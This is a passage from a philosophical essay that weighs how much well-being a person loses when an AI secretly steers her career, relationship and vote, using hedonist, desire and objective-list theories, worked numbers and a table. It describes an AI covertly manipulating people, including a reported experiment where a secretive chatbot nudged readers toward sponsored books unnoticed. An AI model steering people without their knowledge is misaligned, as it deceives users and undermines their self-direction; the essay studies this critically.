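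To find out, researchers would have to change how much control people have without changing how much they feel they have. Measuring autonomy by questionnaire isn't enough. *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, for example, describes a scale on which people rate whether they feel that a choice expresses who they are, and someone who didn't notice a nudge could sincerely agree. The book experiment comes closer, because the secretive chatbot influenced people's choices and most of them didn't notice. But it measured satisfaction by people's own ratings and their decisions about a dollar. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist could accept every result and still disagree about whether the steered readers had lost anything.

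### What people would give up for self-direction

Another way to estimate the loss is to ask what people would give up to avoid it. In *Would you choose to be happy?* (2017), Matthew Adler, Paul Dolan and Georgios Kavetsos asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between imaginary lives, such as one with high happiness and low income and another with the reverse. The alternatives to happiness were income, physical health, family, career success and education, but not self-direction. Most people chose the happier life, though a considerable number put health first.

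In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues gave people hypothetical choices, such as one between a better-paid job and a job that left more time for sleep, and asked which option they would pick and which would make them happier. The two answers usually matched. When they didn't, the control people expected to have over their lives was one factor that helped explain their choice. This suggests that people want control for more than the happiness they expect from it, though some may have been thinking of the feeling of control rather than actual control.

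A survey designed for Mara's case would ask people to choose between two lives that feel the same, one of which is secretly steered. It would then reduce the pleasure in the free life until they had no preference. Someone who is indifferent between Mara's life with 100 units of pleasure and a life like Nell's with 88 values self-direction at 12 units.

For a desire theorist, this is close to a direct measurement of the loss, because what matters on his theory is how strongly people want things. He would still have to exclude people who chose the free life as a protest against hidden control or for their children's sake. If he follows Heathwood, he would also check that self-direction really appeals to them. And he would need Mara's own answer, because an average of 12 could mean that half the population would give up 24 units and the other half nothing.

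A hedonist would interpret the same answers differently. On this view, someone who gives up 12 units of pleasure for self-direction whose absence she would never feel has made her life 12 units worse. She may strongly prefer self-direction, but the hedonist would say she is mistaken about what is good for her.

An objective-list theorist could treat the survey as evidence without treating it as decisive, because people can undervalue a good they have never had to do without. Even if nobody would give up a single unit for self-direction, she could still think self-direction was good for them. Reichlin would find that harder to say, because his test for what belongs on the list depends partly on what most people want and miss.

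### Choosing a comparison

The size of the loss also depends on what we compare Mara's life with. If the AI had left her alone, advertisers, relatives and luck would still have shaped her life, as they shape Nell's.

People can have plenty of control left to lose even in a world full of advertising. In the book experiment, putting sponsored books at the top of a search page, a common form of advertising, hardly changed what people picked, but the secretive chatbot nearly doubled the rate at which they picked a sponsored book. This gives some reason to doubt the argument that the AI took nothing from her because nobody is free of influence anyway.

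A missed bus or her mother's open advice to become a teacher might also change the course of Mara's life, but neither would frustrate her wish not to have her life secretly directed.

Hidden advertising is harder to account for. If Mara and Nell both want no secret influence at all, one supermarket shelf arranged to influence shoppers without their noticing is enough to frustrate the wish, and Nell's standard score drops from 22 to 10, the same as Mara's. On that reading, almost everyone's wish was frustrated before the AI existed, so the AI took nothing more from Mara. More likely, the wish can be satisfied to different degrees, or it mainly concerns big decisions.

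The loss is also harder to measure if several companies have such systems. Suppose that if this AI hadn't steered Mara, a rival's would have, and would have left her with only 60 units of pleasure. A hedonist who compares her life with what would otherwise have happened must conclude that this AI made her 40 units better off. That sounds like praising a mugger for taking £50 because another mugger would have taken £80. We could instead compare Mara's life with one in which nobody steers her. That would measure how much she loses by being steered at all, rather than what difference this AI made, and would help us decide whether anyone should be allowed to steer people this way.

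### Where the verdict changes

Suppose a theory counts both pleasure and autonomy, and that each point of autonomy is worth *w* units of pleasure:

well-being = pleasure + (*w* × autonomy)

With the earlier illustrative weights, Mara keeps 35 of 100 points of autonomy when the AI steers her career, her relationship and her vote. Suppose that without the AI she would have had 70 units of pleasure, and ordinary influences would have left her with 80 points of autonomy. The last row of the table shows an imaginary life with no such influences.

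| Life | Pleasure | Autonomy | Total if *w* = 0.2 | Total if *w* = 0.5 | Total if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered by the AI | 100 | 35 | 107 | 117.5 | 135 |
| Ordinary life without the AI | 70 | 80 | 86 | 110 | 150 |
| Perfectly free life | 70 | 100 | 90 | 120 | 170 |

Steering gives Mara 30 more units of pleasure and 45 fewer points of autonomy than the ordinary life she would otherwise have had. It leaves her worse off if *w* is above 30 ÷ 45, or about 0.67. Compared with the perfectly free life, she loses 65 points of autonomy, and the threshold falls to about 0.46. If *w* is 0.5, she is better off than in the ordinary life but worse off than in the perfectly free one.

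These thresholds depend on the theory of well-being. If pleasure in false things counts for half, Mara's 100 units become 80. The steering then gains her only 10 units over the ordinary life, so a weight above 0.22 makes it bad for her overall.

If autonomy has diminishing returns, as Hooker's view suggests, the threshold rises instead. Taking the square root of the points again gives Mara about 5.9 units of autonomy, compared with 8.9 for the ordinary life. The steering is then bad for her overall only if each of these units is worth more than about 10 units of pleasure, which would make complete autonomy worth almost 100, compared with 67 on the first method. The steering is easier to justify because Mara keeps the points that matter most. If the AI took those too, she would lose the equivalent of nearly 60 more units of pleasure at the new threshold.

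On a desire theory, the strength of her wish for self-direction does the work of *w*. Call it *s*, and suppose again that without the AI she would have stayed single while longing for a partner:

steered: 8 + 8 − *s*

unsteered: 8 − 8 + *s*

The two lives are equally good for Mara when *s* is 8, that is, when she wants self-direction as much as she wants a loving partner. The threshold is the same if a frustrated desire counts only as a missed gain. Mara's wish for self-direction has a strength of 6, so the steering leaves her better off. It would leave a woman who cared more about running her own life than about love worse off, even if she never doubted that she was running it.

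Suppose an AI does to a thousand people what it did to Mara, giving each of them 30 more units of pleasure and 45 fewer points of autonomy. On a theory where the value of autonomy varies with how much people care about it, *w* might be 0.2 for 800 of them and 1 for the other 200. Each of the 800 gains 21 units overall, and each of the 200 loses 15. Total well-being rises by 13,800 units. In a satisfaction survey, all thousand would report being happier, and nobody could tell from their answers which 200 were worse off.
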